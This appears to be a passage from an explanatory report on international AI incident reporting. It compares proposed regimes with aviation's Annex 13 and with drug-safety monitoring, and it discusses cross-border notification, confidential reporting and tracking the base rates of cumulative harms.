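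Aviation investigators usually learn of a crash where it happens, but in several AI incidents the developer was the first to understand what had occurred. Annex 13 covers a similar situation in aviation. If the country where a serious incident happened does not know about it, the country where the aircraft is registered or the airline is based must notify that country. A similar rule for AI would have required the United States to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but only once OpenAI had told US officials.

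### What AI proposals borrow

Singapore's proposed reporting pilot already cites aviation, and researchers have drawn more detailed comparisons. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the EU AI Act's reporting rules. He recommends separating reports from legal liability and creating independent investigation authorities.

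NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A similar system for AI could not replace the reports that regulators need for enforcement, so a developer might have to file an extra report.

Medicines are a better comparison than aviation for harms that build up across many users. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI incidents against eight criteria for alerting other countries. The criteria worked reliably for severe, distinct events such as a cyberattack, but less well for harms with no clear beginning or end. The paper cites OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No country could lead an investigation into these cases the way one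 does after a plane crash.

Drug regulators look for patterns across individual cases. AI authorities could do something similar, but half a million reports a week would overwhelm any office. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that authorities track how often a harm normally occurs and respond when that rate changes abnormally. Developers would first have to measure the harm in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic currently use different categories for their users' psychological problems, so officials could not compare or add up their figures.

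*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends common incident categories, reliable identification of models, and safety notices between countries, but it does not call for identical laws.
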